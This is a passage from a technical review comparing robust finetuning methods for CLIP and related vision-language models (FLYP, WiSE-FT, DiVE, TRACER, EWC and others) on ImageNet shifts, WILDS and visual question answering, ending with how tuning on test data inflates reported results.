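−log [exp *z*ᵧ / Σₖ *n*ₖ exp *z*ₖ] = −log [*n*ᵧ exp *z*ᵧ / Σₖ *n*ₖ exp *z*ₖ] + log *n*ᵧ.

The last term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it has no effect on training. The rest is cross-entropy with each class weighted by how often it occurs in the batch. With 128 images of each class, the class weights cancel and leave ordinary two-class cross-entropy, so the duplicate captions do no harm in this half of the loss.

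Masking leaves only one correct caption in the denominator, against 128 wrong ones. To give the correct caption a probability of one half, the model must now score its class higher by ln 128, or about 4.9, whereas a tie was enough without masking. This makes the loss much stricter, which could lower accuracy whether or not matching the pretraining loss has a special benefit.

The same weighting may help explain the gain on iWildCam, where some classes are far more common than others. FLYP includes the class counts during training but not when it classifies a new image. This is close to a known correction for unequal class sizes that helps rare classes, which count as much as common ones in macro F1. Adding the same weights to ordinary cross-entropy would test this explanation.

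It can't explain the ImageNet results, because ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size. The remaining differences there from cross-entropy with trained text embeddings are that FLYP compares each image with fewer candidate classes and also matches captions to images. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences, and Goyal and colleagues leave open why FLYP succeeds.

### A comparison that ranks FLYP below full finetuning

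In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) finetuned the smaller ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with several methods. Their own method, GRACE, aims both to keep accuracy on shifted data and to resist images altered by an attacker. In their summary, FLYP averages 55.3% accuracy on shifted data, below the 56.6% of full finetuning.

Half the weight in this average goes to three shifted versions of ImageNet: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. The other half goes to eight different tasks, such as recognising car models or flower species, for which the finetuned models were not trained.

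| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | V2, R and Sketch | ImageNet-A | Eight other tasks | Average in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4% | 55.6% | 32.7% | 59.3% | 57.4% |
| Full finetuning | 74.9% | 56.0% | 22.5% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| FLYP | 72.2% | 56.3% | 30.1% | 54.4% | 55.3% |

FLYP is slightly ahead of full finetuning on the ImageNet shifts and leads by 7.6 points on ImageNet-A, which the summary counts separately. Its deficit comes entirely from the other tasks, which measure how much general ability a model has kept. The gap is especially large on car models, where FLYP scored 33.7% and full finetuning 45.4%.

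Studies even disagree about whether FLYP or full finetuning does better on other tasks. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, finetuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and then tested it on ten other tasks. FLYP averaged 49.5% and full finetuning 35.7%.

The training settings probably didn't suit FLYP. It scored 2.7 points lower on ImageNet than full finetuning, although it had outscored full finetuning in the original FLYP paper. Chopra and colleagues say that all baselines shared one optimization schedule, and they list a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, batches of 256 and 50 epochs. GRACE uses LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to frozen weights and tolerates high learning rates. If FLYP used these settings too, its learning rate was 20 times the 10⁻⁵ that Suzuki and colleagues chose for it by validation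 accuracy, and it trained for five times as many epochs.

The paper also reports results for ViT-B/16, in which FLYP beats full finetuning by 4.2 points on the ImageNet shifts. But the FLYP scores are the same as those in the original paper, so they probably don't come from a new test.

### How large the lead is in other papers

Several later papers report results for both FLYP and full finetuning on ViT-B/16. Kim and colleagues, whose unusually good finetuning baseline came up earlier, do so in *StarFT* (2025), which adds a term to FLYP that discourages the model from using features unrelated to the class. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues also report both in *TRACER* (2026). The next table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A, the four sets that all these papers share.

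| Results from | Model | Full finetuning | FLYP | FLYP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 55.3% | 60.5% | 5.2 |
| Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 57.1% | 60.6% | 3.5 |
| *StarFT*, as listed by Morelli and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 59.1% | 60.6% | 1.5 |
| Chopra and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 47.6% | 49.7% | 2.1 |

FLYP's reported accuracy on ViT-B/16 is almost the same across papers. Some of the papers may not have trained their own FLYP models, but Suzuki and colleagues did and got 60.7%, so the method looks reproducible. The reported accuracy of full finetuning varies by almost 4 points, so FLYP's lead could be from 1.5 to 5.2 points, depending on the baseline. All four comparisons favour FLYP, but a well-chosen recipe for ordinary finetuning seems to provide much of the benefit.

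Reported results on ObjectNet are less consistent. The original paper gives 58.7% for FLYP, whereas Suzuki and colleagues and Asadollahzadeh and colleagues both give 54.8%. A plausible cause is that the groups test differently, since ObjectNet results depend on the class names in the prompts.

*StarFT* found almost no advantage for FLYP on WILDS. On FMoW's shifted images, FLYP scored 40.1% and full finetuning 40.2%. On images from iWildCam's original cameras, FLYP's macro F1 was 48.5, which was 1.3 points above full finetuning. Goyal and colleagues had reported 52.2 and a lead of 4.1 points. The 3.7-point gap between the two FLYP scores is several times the ±0.6 interval that Goyal and colleagues gave, but that interval covers only variation between runs of one recipe.

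### Newer methods that limit change

The three newer methods below each add a term that keeps the model close to what it learned in pretraining. DiVE and TRACER add theirs to FLYP's loss, and SAE-FT adds its term to ordinary cross-entropy.

DiVE, the method of Suzuki and colleagues, requires an additional set of captioned images. They used CC3M, which has about 3 million image-caption pairs. The difference vector of an image or caption in this set is its current embedding minus its embedding before finetuning. DiVE penalises each difference vector for deviating from the running average of all difference vectors, and from the difference vector of the caption or image it is paired with. These penalties favour moving every embedding by the same vector, which would keep the distances between embeddings the same.

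DiVE raised average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 59.5% to 63.2%. Suzuki and colleagues attribute this to letting all embeddings move together, because forcing the difference vectors of the reference images to zero gave only 60.7%. But their difference vectors had an average length of only 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, for embeddings of length 1, so DiVE barely moved the reference embeddings. DiVE also penalised departures from its constraint 1,000 times as heavily as the zero-vector method did, and applied the constraint to captions as well as images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the embeddings move together.

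More reference data raised DiVE's accuracy from 60.6% with 8,000 pairs to 62.3% with 118,000. Training on the full collection took 59 minutes per epoch, compared with 36 for FLYP, and used almost three times as much memory.

SAE-FT, from Morelli and colleagues, trains only the image encoder and a head, and adds a penalty based on their sparse autoencoder. The penalty is low when the autoencoder can express the change in an image's features as a change in components such as "ladder", and when the image activates no components that were inactive before finetuning. The model can still give more or less weight to components that were already active.

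The choice of autoencoder has a large effect. Raising the number of active components from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy on four shifted sets from 64.6% to 60.7%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalty for this test, so a better result may be possible.

TRACER adds distillation to FLYP, training the model to match a teacher as well as the captions. The teacher is an average of the model's own weights over the course of training. Common methods use an exponential moving average, which gradually forgets the early weights and ends up close to the current model, so it stops holding the model back. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues instead give most weight to the beginning and end of training, in proportion to

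1 / √(τ(1 − τ)),

where τ is the fraction of training completed. By this formula, the first tenth of training makes up about 41% of the teacher at the halfway point and still 20% at the end. TRACER thus builds something like WiSE-FT's average into the training.

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compare TRACER, which uses a moving teacher, with distillation from the fixed zero-shot model. TRACER averaged 65.5% accuracy on four shifted sets, and distillation from the fixed model averaged 59.6%. They attribute the gap to the moving teacher, but TRACER also combines four distillation losses, so the teacher is not the only difference. The interval between teacher updates made little difference to shifted accuracy, which stayed between 64.0% and 64.2% on five sets for intervals from 1 to 2,500 steps.

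The table compares the three methods on ViT-B/16, again with four shifted sets. Each gain is measured against FLYP's result in the same paper. The first row is FLYP with weight averaging, as Goyal and colleagues tested it.

| Method | What it constrains | ImageNet | Four shifted sets | Gain over FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP, averaged | Final weights, by mixing in the zero-shot ones | 82.9% | 63.7% | 3.2 |
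| DiVE | Changes in the embeddings of reference images and captions | 82.5% | 64.7% | 4.1 |
| SAE-FT | Which components the image features use | 82.9% | 64.6% | 4.0 |
| TRACER | Outputs, by matching an average of past weights | 82.8% | 65.5% | 4.9 |

The gains of 4 to 5 points over FLYP are much larger than the differences between papers in FLYP's results on these sets, which are about 0.2 points, and the variation between seeds, which is 0.1 to 0.2 points.

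The gains shrink to between 0.9 and 1.8 points when compared with averaged FLYP. In Suzuki and colleagues' own comparison on all five shifted sets, DiVE scored 63.2%, against 62.3% for averaged FLYP. DiVE led by more on the ten other tasks, 63.7% to 57.3%, so it is more useful for keeping general ability than for ImageNet shifts alone.

Differences of a point or two between papers are too small to rank the methods. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues list LP-FT twice, with averages of 61.3% and 59.4% on these four sets. That 1.9-point gap within one paper is larger than TRACER's lead over DiVE, SAE-FT or averaged FLYP. Of the three, TRACER has the strongest evidence, but it needs to be tested against the others with the same code.

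The gains also depend on the model. TRACER improved FLYP's shifted accuracy by 3.9 points on ViT-L/14 but by only 0.03 on a CLIP ResNet-50, where shifted accuracy was 42.7% with either method.

SAE-FT's results also weaken the argument that finetuning must match the pretraining loss, because SAE-FT uses cross-entropy and never updates the text encoder. The autoencoder doesn't seem essential on ImageNet either. When Morelli and colleagues replaced it with their simpler penalty on the squared change in the image features, they got 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% on the four shifted sets, both within 0.1 points of SAE-FT. The autoencoder may matter more where the zero-shot model is weak. On images from iWildCam's new cameras, SAE-FT scored 38.1 and the simpler penalty 34.7, although SAE-FT's standard deviation was 1.6 points.

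## Whether the gains hold for other models and finetuning datasets

Most of the comparisons so far used CLIP's ViT-B/16, finetuned on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Many users start from a different model and have far fewer labels. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) varied both the model and the finetuning data. Some of their models lost more than half their accuracy on shifted data, though much of that loss depended on the finetuning recipe.

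### Finetuning on each shifted set in turn

Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), consists of eight shifted versions of ImageNet. Five are the test sets from the ImageNet experiments above. The other three are altered copies of ImageNet's standard test images. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing imitate cartoons and drawings, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions.

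The researchers finetune a model on one set, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for each of the eight. Let *A*₀(*j*) be the model's accuracy on set *j* before finetuning, and *A*ᵢ(*j*) its accuracy on set *j* after finetuning on set *i*. The score for finetuning on set *i* is

score(*i*) = (1/7) Σ [*A*ᵢ(*j*) − *A*₀(*j*)], summed over the seven sets *j* other than *i*.

The benchmark's overall score is the average of the eight scores. An average of −10 means finetuning on one dataset typically lowers accuracy on the others by 10 points.

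Of the eight sets, ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C contain versions of the same photographs, so a model finetuned on one has already seen the labels for the other two. This overlap should make finetuning look less harmful. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover only some of the classes, and a model finetuned on one of them may get worse at the rest, which would make finetuning look more harmful.

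In the main experiment, each model trained for 10 epochs using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001. The models had already been finetuned on ImageNet-1K, the standard ImageNet training set, so they started with a working classifier head. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, lost 38.1 points on average, and OpenAI's CLIP lost 38.0. A model pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K lost 5.5 points, while a ViT-B/16 pretrained only on ImageNet-1K gained 1.3. Three runs with different seeds gave almost identical averages.

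The change also depended on the finetuning set. For the ImageNet-1K model, it ranged from a loss of 4.0 points after finetuning on ImageNet-A to a gain of 5.9 points after finetuning on ImageNet-C.

Hwang and colleagues also tested web-pretrained models that had never trained on ImageNet, using zero-shot heads. Finetuning lowered the average accuracy of a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B from 53.5% to 16.1%. For the smaller ViT-B/32, the loss grew with the amount of pretraining data, from 7.3 points with 100 million LAION images to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with two billion. The 100-million-image model came from a different research project, so it may differ in other ways too. The loss also varied with architecture, as a ConvNeXt pretrained on LAION-2B lost 16.9 points, less than half as much as the ViT-B/16.

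### The remedies under the same recipe

The next table shows the average change in accuracy for CLIP and the newer, related models SigLIP and SigLIP 2. All use zero-shot heads, the same finetuning datasets and the same SGD recipe.

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | −37.4 | −21.3 | −25.7 |
| FLYP | −36.6 | −24.0 | −28.7 |
| WiSE-FT, mixing coefficient 0.5 | −23.2 | −4.3 | −7.3 |
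| EWC | −13.1 | −1.9 | −3.1 |
| Average of four models' weights | −18.9 | −2.2 | −4.2 |

FLYP barely helped CLIP and made both SigLIP models worse. WiSE-FT recovered 14 of the 37 points that CLIP lost and most of what SigLIP lost. Every method in the table still left all three models less accurate than before finetuning.

EWC (elastic weight consolidation) did best on all three. It is an older method for learning a new task without forgetting a previous one, and it adds a penalty to the loss:

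penalty = λ Σₖ *F*ₖ(θₖ − θ₀ₖ)²

Here θₖ is a weight, θ₀ₖ is its value before finetuning, and *F*ₖ is an estimate of how much that weight matters to what the model already does. If every *F*ₖ were 1, this would be the ordinary penalty on weight changes. The last row of the table averages the weights of the pretrained model, the fully finetuned model, the EWC model, and one trained to match both the old outputs and the new labels.

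EWC's advantage comes partly from learning less from the finetuning data. With the ImageNet-1K model, full finetuning on ImageNet-A reached 97.5% accuracy on the training images, while EWC reached 54.3% and WiSE-FT 56.6%. A method can score well on this benchmark by leaving the model nearly unchanged. The benchmark score alone doesn't show this, because the benchmark trains on every image in the finetuning set and leaves none for testing.

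A better mixing coefficient reduces WiSE-FT's accuracy loss but doesn't eliminate it. Hwang and colleagues tried nine coefficients on the LAION-2B model with an ImageNet head and chose the best one by its test results. It was 0.1, the smallest they tried, which gives the pretrained weights 90% of the weight in the average. The loss fell from 21.6 points at 0.5 to 2.4 at 0.1. In the ImageNet trials, however, averages often beat both the zero-shot and the finetuned model.

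LP-FT, which trains a linear probe and then finetunes the whole model, didn't help either. It lost 37.1 points with the LAION-2B model that had an ImageNet head, about the same as full finetuning. Linear probing alone, which keeps the image encoder frozen, lost only 2.0, so nearly all of LP-FT's loss came from unfreezing the encoder.

### How far the result depends on the recipe

Most work on finetuning CLIP, including the original WiSE-FT and FLYP papers, uses AdamW with a learning rate near 10⁻⁵. Hwang and colleagues repeated full finetuning with these settings. The LAION-2B model's accuracy loss fell from 38.1 points to 4.8 with an ImageNet head, and from 37.4 to 2.6 with a zero-shot head. Both versions reached more than 99% accuracy on their finetuning images, so undertraining doesn't explain the smaller losses.

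The benchmark reports changes, but adding each change to the starting accuracy gives the average accuracy after finetuning.

| ViT-B/16 pretrained on | Before | After SGD at 0.001 | After AdamW at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 42.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-21K | 57.8% | 52.3% | 55.6% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs, ImageNet head | 60.6% | 22.6% | 54.9% |
| LAION-2B, ImageNet head | 61.5% | 23.4% | 56.7% |
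| LAION-2B, zero-shot head | 53.5% | 16.1% | 50.9% |

Among the four models with ImageNet heads, the two pretrained on web data lose the most accuracy with either optimizer. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the severity of the loss depends on the optimizer and learning rate, but the ordering of the pretraining datasets doesn't. This holds when the datasets are ordered by loss, but not when they are ordered by final accuracy. After SGD, the LAION-2B model is about 21 points less accurate than the ImageNet-1K model. After AdamW, it is about 12 points more accurate, the highest in the table. Hwang and colleagues' warning that the largest pretraining datasets can give the worst finetuned models therefore applies to the SGD recipe, but not to the AdamW recipe that CLIP users normally choose.

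AdamW can cause large drops at some learning rates. At 0.001, the LAION-2B model with a zero-shot head lost 52.1 points and classified only 51.1% of its own finetuning images correctly. Even the ImageNet-1K model lost 30.5 points.

Lowering the learning rate fixed the loss of shifted accuracy with AdamW but not with SGD. Hwang and colleagues finetuned the LAION-2B model using SGD at learning rates of 0.0005, 0.0001 and 0.00005, for up to 25 epochs. The lower rates slowed the loss, but by the time the model had fitted its finetuning set, it had still lost much more than the 5.5 points the ImageNet-21K model lost. Changing the weight decay didn't help either, since the model lost 38.1 points without any and more at every other setting.

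This pattern could be due to large first-layer gradients, which Kumar and colleagues blamed for SGD's weakness on transformers pretrained with AdamW. Lowering the learning rate slows every layer by the same factor, so it would delay the damage without preventing it. Hwang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but one of their measurements fits it. Finetuning on ImageNet-R changed the features of the two web-pretrained models far more than those of the other models, especially in the early layers.

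The explanation is probably incomplete. Vision Transformers are usually also pretrained on ImageNet-21K with an Adam-family optimizer, yet this model lost only 5.5 points under SGD. Freezing the first layer of the LAION-2B model would test the explanation directly. Hwang and colleagues instead froze a layer in the sixth block, where the features had changed most, and the loss grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points.

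The AdamW results cover only ordinary full finetuning, so it is unclear how much WiSE-FT, FLYP or EWC would add when there are only 2.6 points to recover. The SGD results show that these methods can't make up for a badly chosen recipe, but not that they fail on other finetuning data.

### Small finetuning sets

Hwang and colleagues looked for other causes of the collapse, mostly under the SGD recipe. Higher starting accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain why the web-pretrained models lost more. The ImageNet-21K model started less than 4 points below the LAION-2B model but lost about a seventh as much.

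They next considered whether overfitting caused the collapse. If the web-pretrained models had fitted the finetuning images too quickly, their accuracy on those images should have risen fastest. But the ImageNet-21K model learned fastest and OpenAI's model slowest, while only the web-pretrained models collapsed, early in training. Choosing the best epoch using held-out images from the finetuning set didn't help, and the LAION-2B model still lost 40.4 points.

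The researchers finetuned models with ImageNet heads on ImageNet's standard test images to check whether cartoons and sketches were the cause. These 50,000 photographs cover all 1,000 classes, and the models had already trained on photographs of the same kind.

| Shifted set | ImageNet-1K model | LAION-2B model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +0.4 | −16.2 |
| ImageNet-R | +2.9 | −32.5 |
| ImageNet Sketch | +1.5 | −32.0 |
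| ObjectNet | +4.2 | −20.7 |
| ImageNet-A | +8.3 | −28.9 |

The LAION-2B model lost 26 points on average over these five sets, even though the finetuning images covered every class. The collapse therefore doesn't require an unusual image style or missing classes.

The number of finetuning images affected accuracy. When Hwang and colleagues finetuned the LAION-2B model with its zero-shot head on a few images per class from ImageNet's training set, its accuracy fell sharply on both ImageNet and shifted data. It fell less with more images per class. For models pretrained on ImageNet labels, by contrast, accuracy on shifted data declined gradually as the finetuning set grew.

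Hwang and colleagues call the size of the finetuning set a major determinant of the damage, and report that the damage persisted when they varied the learning rate and the number of epochs. But their AdamW runs used equally small sets, including the 7,500 photographs of ImageNet-A, and the model with the zero-shot head lost only 2.6 points on average. A small finetuning set seems to do much harm only when the recipe is bad.

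### When linear probing does worst

Li and colleagues, whose tracking of shifted accuracy during training is described above, compared seven ways to finetune a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K: linear probing, full finetuning, and five methods that train only a small number of weights, such as the bias terms or small matrices added to the attention layers. They finetuned each model on one of DomainNet's six image styles and tested it on the others.

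Linear probing had the lowest average score on shifted data, 61%, and full finetuning the highest, 73%. The other five methods were close to full finetuning. In the ten-shift comparison by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, linear probing had done better, leading by 24 points on DomainNet.

The pretrained features are the most likely reason for the reversal. The earlier DomainNet experiment used a CLIP ResNet-50, which was presumably pretrained on many captioned sketches and paintings. ImageNet-21K consists mainly of photographs, so features learned from it provide less information for classifying drawings. This fits the theory of distorted features, which predicts an advantage for probing only when the pretrained features are good.

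The choice of finetuning images may also contribute. Five of the six DomainNet styles are unlike photographs, so full finetuning can teach the encoder something about drawings that helps with other styles. Models finetuned on real photographs had the lowest average shifted score, 64%, while those finetuned on infographics averaged 73%. The comparison is confounded because the shifted test data for the infographics models includes photographs, which are probably easier.

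Li and colleagues report the highest accuracy on shifted data each model reached during training, which hides any later decline. This favours full finetuning if its accuracy on shifted data peaks early. This reporting choice is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because full finetuning still trailed in the earlier study when the researchers chose its settings on the shifted test data.

Li and colleagues' ranking of the methods is more informative than their scores, which are high for DomainNet. In *LARGO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) finetuned a smaller Vision Transformer on DomainNet's real photographs. Average accuracy on four other styles was 33.4% with full finetuning and 19.8% with linear probing. This gap is weak support for Li and colleagues' ranking because the linear probes look undertrained. Linear probing reached only 23.6% on ImageNet in the same paper.

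### A few labels on WILDS

Zero-shot CLIP scores low on the WILDS datasets, and finetuning on even a small set improves its scores. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*, Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023) finetuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on random fractions of FMoW and iWildCam. The table gives scores on shifted data, averaged over three runs. The FMoW scores are accuracy over all regions rather than the worst one, and the iWildCam scores are macro F1.

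| Share of training data | FMoW, linear probing | FMoW, full finetuning | iWildCam, linear probing | iWildCam, full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 17.8 | 17.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 3% | 30.8 | 37.9 | 15.9 | 18.2 |
| 10% | 35.4 | 45.2 | 18.2 | 22.1 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 49.9 | 21.8 | 24.6 |
| 100% | 40.4 | 55.6 | 23.5 | 25.4 |

With 3% of the data (about 3,900 photographs for iWildCam), full finetuning more than doubled the zero-shot score on both datasets. It also beat linear probing at every size. The comparison favours full finetuning somewhat, because it started from the zero-shot model, while the probes started from a random head.

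Additional labels helped less on shifted data than on the original distribution. When the share of iWildCam training data rose from 30% to 100%, full finetuning gained 7.1 points at the original cameras but only 0.8 at new ones. A random sample of the training set already includes most of its cameras, so the extra photographs mainly show the same places. Photographs from additional cameras would probably have helped more.

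Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also averaged the weights from the last ten epochs of each run. When they finetuned on all the data, averaging raised the scores on shifted data by 2.4 points for both datasets. When they used 3% of the data, it lowered the FMoW score by 1.3 points and barely changed the iWildCam score. They chose each learning rate from four widely spaced values by comparing scores on shifted data, so all these results are somewhat optimistic for a user who has no such data.

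Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, compared remedies on small datasets using ViT-B/16. They call a remedy significantly better if its accuracy on shifted data is higher than a reference model's and at least one standard deviation above the baseline trend, both with the full dataset and with most of the smaller ones. WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only remedy that met this standard on ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon17.

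The reference model was a Vision Transformer pretrained on images without captions, so passing these tests reflects the switch to CLIP as well as the remedy. The scores for CLIP alone are more useful. The table gives the original score, then the shifted score, averaged over two runs.

| Training images | WiSE-FT | LP-FT | Greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, 1,370 | 19.8 / 22.9 | 19.9 / 19.9 | 20.7 / 16.8 |
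| iWildCam, 12,973 | 31.8 / 31.6 | 32.6 / 23.9 | 28.3 / 22.7 |
| iWildCam, all | 53.2 / 44.9 | 49.9 / 33.9 | 42.4 / 35.1 |
| Camelyon17, 3,000 | 93.2 / 88.9 | 87.6 / 80.8 | 75.7 / 76.2 |
| Camelyon17, all | 99.5 / 94.4 | 99.2 / 87.7 | 95.2 / 89.6 |

On iWildCam, WiSE-FT scored 3.0 points higher than LP-FT on new cameras with the smallest set and 11.0 points higher with the full set. With the two smaller sets, the methods were about equally accurate on the original cameras and differed mainly on the new ones.

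WiSE-FT's lead over LP-FT on Camelyon17 does not come from averaging weights. Singh and colleagues chose the mixing coefficient by accuracy on the original data, and the best value was 1, which leaves the finetuned model unchanged. The "WiSE-FT" result is therefore ordinary full finetuning from the zero-shot head, and its lead must come from the starting head or other settings. Those differences may also explain part of the lead on iWildCam. Zero-shot CLIP scored 51.6% at the new Camelyon17 hospital, barely better than chance on two classes. When its weights were averaged equally with those of a model finetuned on all the training data, shifted accuracy fell from 94.3% to 70.6%.

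These results are compatible with the collapse on ImageNet-RIB. Before finetuning, CLIP classified camera-trap and tumour images poorly, whereas the models in ImageNet-RIB already classified many of the shifted images correctly. The finetuning recipes also differed. Singh and colleagues generally chose the lowest learning rate that still fitted the training data and gave the best original accuracy.

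### Visual question answering

The pattern changes again when a model answers questions about images. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) finetuned PaliGemma-3B, a three-billion-parameter Google model that reads an image and a question and writes a short answer. They trained it on 443,752 questions from VQAv2 and tested it on nine shifted datasets. Six are relatively close to VQAv2, with changes such as rephrased questions or objects removed from the images. The other three use different images and questions, including photographs taken by blind users and questions that require outside knowledge.

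Ten people answered each question. A model's answer gets full credit if at least three of them gave it, and otherwise one third of a point for each person who did. All the finetuned models used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. FTP and SPD limit how far the layers' weights move from their pretrained values.

| Method | VQAv2 | Six closer sets | Three distant sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.4% | 45.7% | 20.1% |
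| Linear probing | 78.2% | 67.4% | 30.2% |
| LP-FT | 86.0% | 73.4% | 31.2% |
| Ordinary finetuning with LoRA | 86.3% | 75.1% | 37.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4% | 63.3% | 33.9% |
| FTP | 81.8% | 72.3% | 42.0% |
| SPD | 87.4% | 75.9% | 38.9% |

Ordinary finetuning improved PaliGemma's accuracy on all nine shifted sets. WiSE-FT lost 14.9 points on VQAv2 and was less accurate than ordinary finetuning on both groups of shifted sets. Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary finetuning doesn't reduce PaliGemma's accuracy on shifted data because it keeps the pretraining loss and every part of the model, whereas finetuning an image classifier usually replaces the text encoder with a classification head. They attribute WiSE-FT's poor results to the large gap between the zero-shot and finetuned models.

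The low zero-shot score may explain both results more simply. As on WILDS, the model had little ability for finetuning to damage, and PaliGemma may also have needed finetuning just to learn the expected form of the answers. Huang and colleagues used only an equal mix, which is a poor choice when the zero-shot model is so weak. Staying close to the pretrained weights can still help. FTP, which does this, scored 4.2 points higher than ordinary finetuning on the distant sets, but 4.5 points lower on VQAv2.

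The harm from averaging also varies with the finetuning run. *LARGO* reports a similar experiment on PaliGemma-3B with a tenth of the VQAv2 training data and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³. Its accuracies are lower because its scoring is stricter, but WiSE-FT trailed ordinary LoRA finetuning by only 0.6 points on VQAv2 and 0.7 on five shifted sets. Training on less data at a lower learning rate probably left the finetuned weights closer to the pretrained ones, so averaging changed them less.

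## Choosing settings without labelled shifted data

The best learning rate, optimizer and mixing coefficient differed between models and datasets in these trials, so copying settings from a paper is risky. A practitioner usually has to choose them before anyone has labelled any images from the new camera or hospital. Settings can be compared on held-out images from the finetuning dataset, but those with similar accuracy there can differ widely on shifted data. For example, the two learning rates that were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet were up to 8 points apart on shifted data.

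Researchers choose settings by one of three scores:

- accuracy on original validation data, which are held-out images from the finetuning distribution
- accuracy on a shifted validation set, which comes from a different source than both the training data and the final test, such as an extra hospital
- accuracy on the shifted test set itself

Anyone can use the original validation data to choose settings, but a model can do well on that data and badly elsewhere. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) explains why. In iWildCam, linking each background to its usual species works on validation photographs from the training cameras but fails on photographs from new cameras.

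Gao and colleagues prove that a linear model has high error on new cameras when it is trained on fewer cameras than there are features that vary by camera. Adding photographs from the same cameras doesn't fix this, and neither would a larger validation set drawn from them.

Practitioners can choose some settings from knowledge of the shift instead of labels. Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from other training cameras that had recorded the same species. This raised the best macro F1 on new cameras from 33.3 to 36.5. For Camelyon17, they varied the stain colours and raised the best accuracy at the test hospital from 75.3% to 90.5%. The approach requires knowing what will change, which is easier for a model that only reads stained slides than for one that must handle any kind of picture.

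### Why choosing on the test set inflates results

Choosing settings by their scores on the shifted test set favours those that scored well by chance. Suppose ten settings have the same true accuracy and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points above that accuracy on average. On Camelyon17, where the random seed alone gave a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best of ten runs would be about 10 points above the mean.

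Choosing settings on a test set can also exploit peculiarities of that set. Teney and colleagues found this in research on VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images (*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, 2020). Its creators split the questions so that answers common in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa. For example, if the answer to most training questions beginning "Is there a" is "yes", the answer to most such test questions is "no". VQA-CP has no official validation set, and almost all published methods used the test set to choose their settings.

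To show how easily a method could exploit the reversal, Teney and colleagues built one that ignores the image and reads only the first few words of the question. It picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions and 49.3% on number questions, while the best published methods in the comparison scored 72.8% and 31.1%. On held-out questions from the original distribution, it scored 55.4% and 11.1%.

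They also trained an ordinary model with a penalty for giving the correct answer when the question came with a random image. The table shows how the penalty's weight affected accuracy. The last column leaves out yes-or-no and number questions, where guessing is easiest.

| Penalty weight | Original validation data | Shifted test set | Shifted test set, other questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 38.8% | 44.0% |
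| 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 46.0% |
| 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 44.2% |

Choosing the weight by overall test accuracy gives a value of 12, which seems to improve the model by 16.6 points. But almost none of that gain appears on the harder questions, and accuracy on the original data falls by 10.5 points. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on original and shifted data, and tuning baselines as carefully as new methods.

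The ImageNet shifts don't involve such a simple reversal, so the inflation is probably smaller for them. But a mixing coefficient chosen on ImageNet-R, for example, would still suit renditions better than other shifts a user might encounter.

### Original or shifted validation data

WILDS provides both kinds of validation data for most of its datasets. Koh and colleagues used this data to compare the two rules, choosing the settings and the stopping point by validation score. The table gives the original score first and the shifted score second.

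| Dataset and score | Chosen on original validation data | Chosen on shifted validation data |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 47.2 / 29.8 | 47.0 / 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 98.7 / 65.8 | 93.2 / 70.3 |
| FMoW (worst-region accuracy) | 58.0 / 31.9 | 57.4 / 32.8 |

Choosing settings with shifted validation data improved the shifted scores on all three image datasets, by 1.2, 4.5 and 0.9 points. It made no difference to the shifted scores on three other WILDS datasets, which cover poverty mapping, product reviews and computer code.

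This is modest evidence for validating on shifted data. Judging by the reported spread between runs, each of the three gains is less than twice its standard error. The networks were older than CLIP and had no zero-shot ability to lose. The searches on iWildCam and Camelyon17 covered only nine combinations of learning rate and regularization. A wider search on CLIP could show a larger difference.

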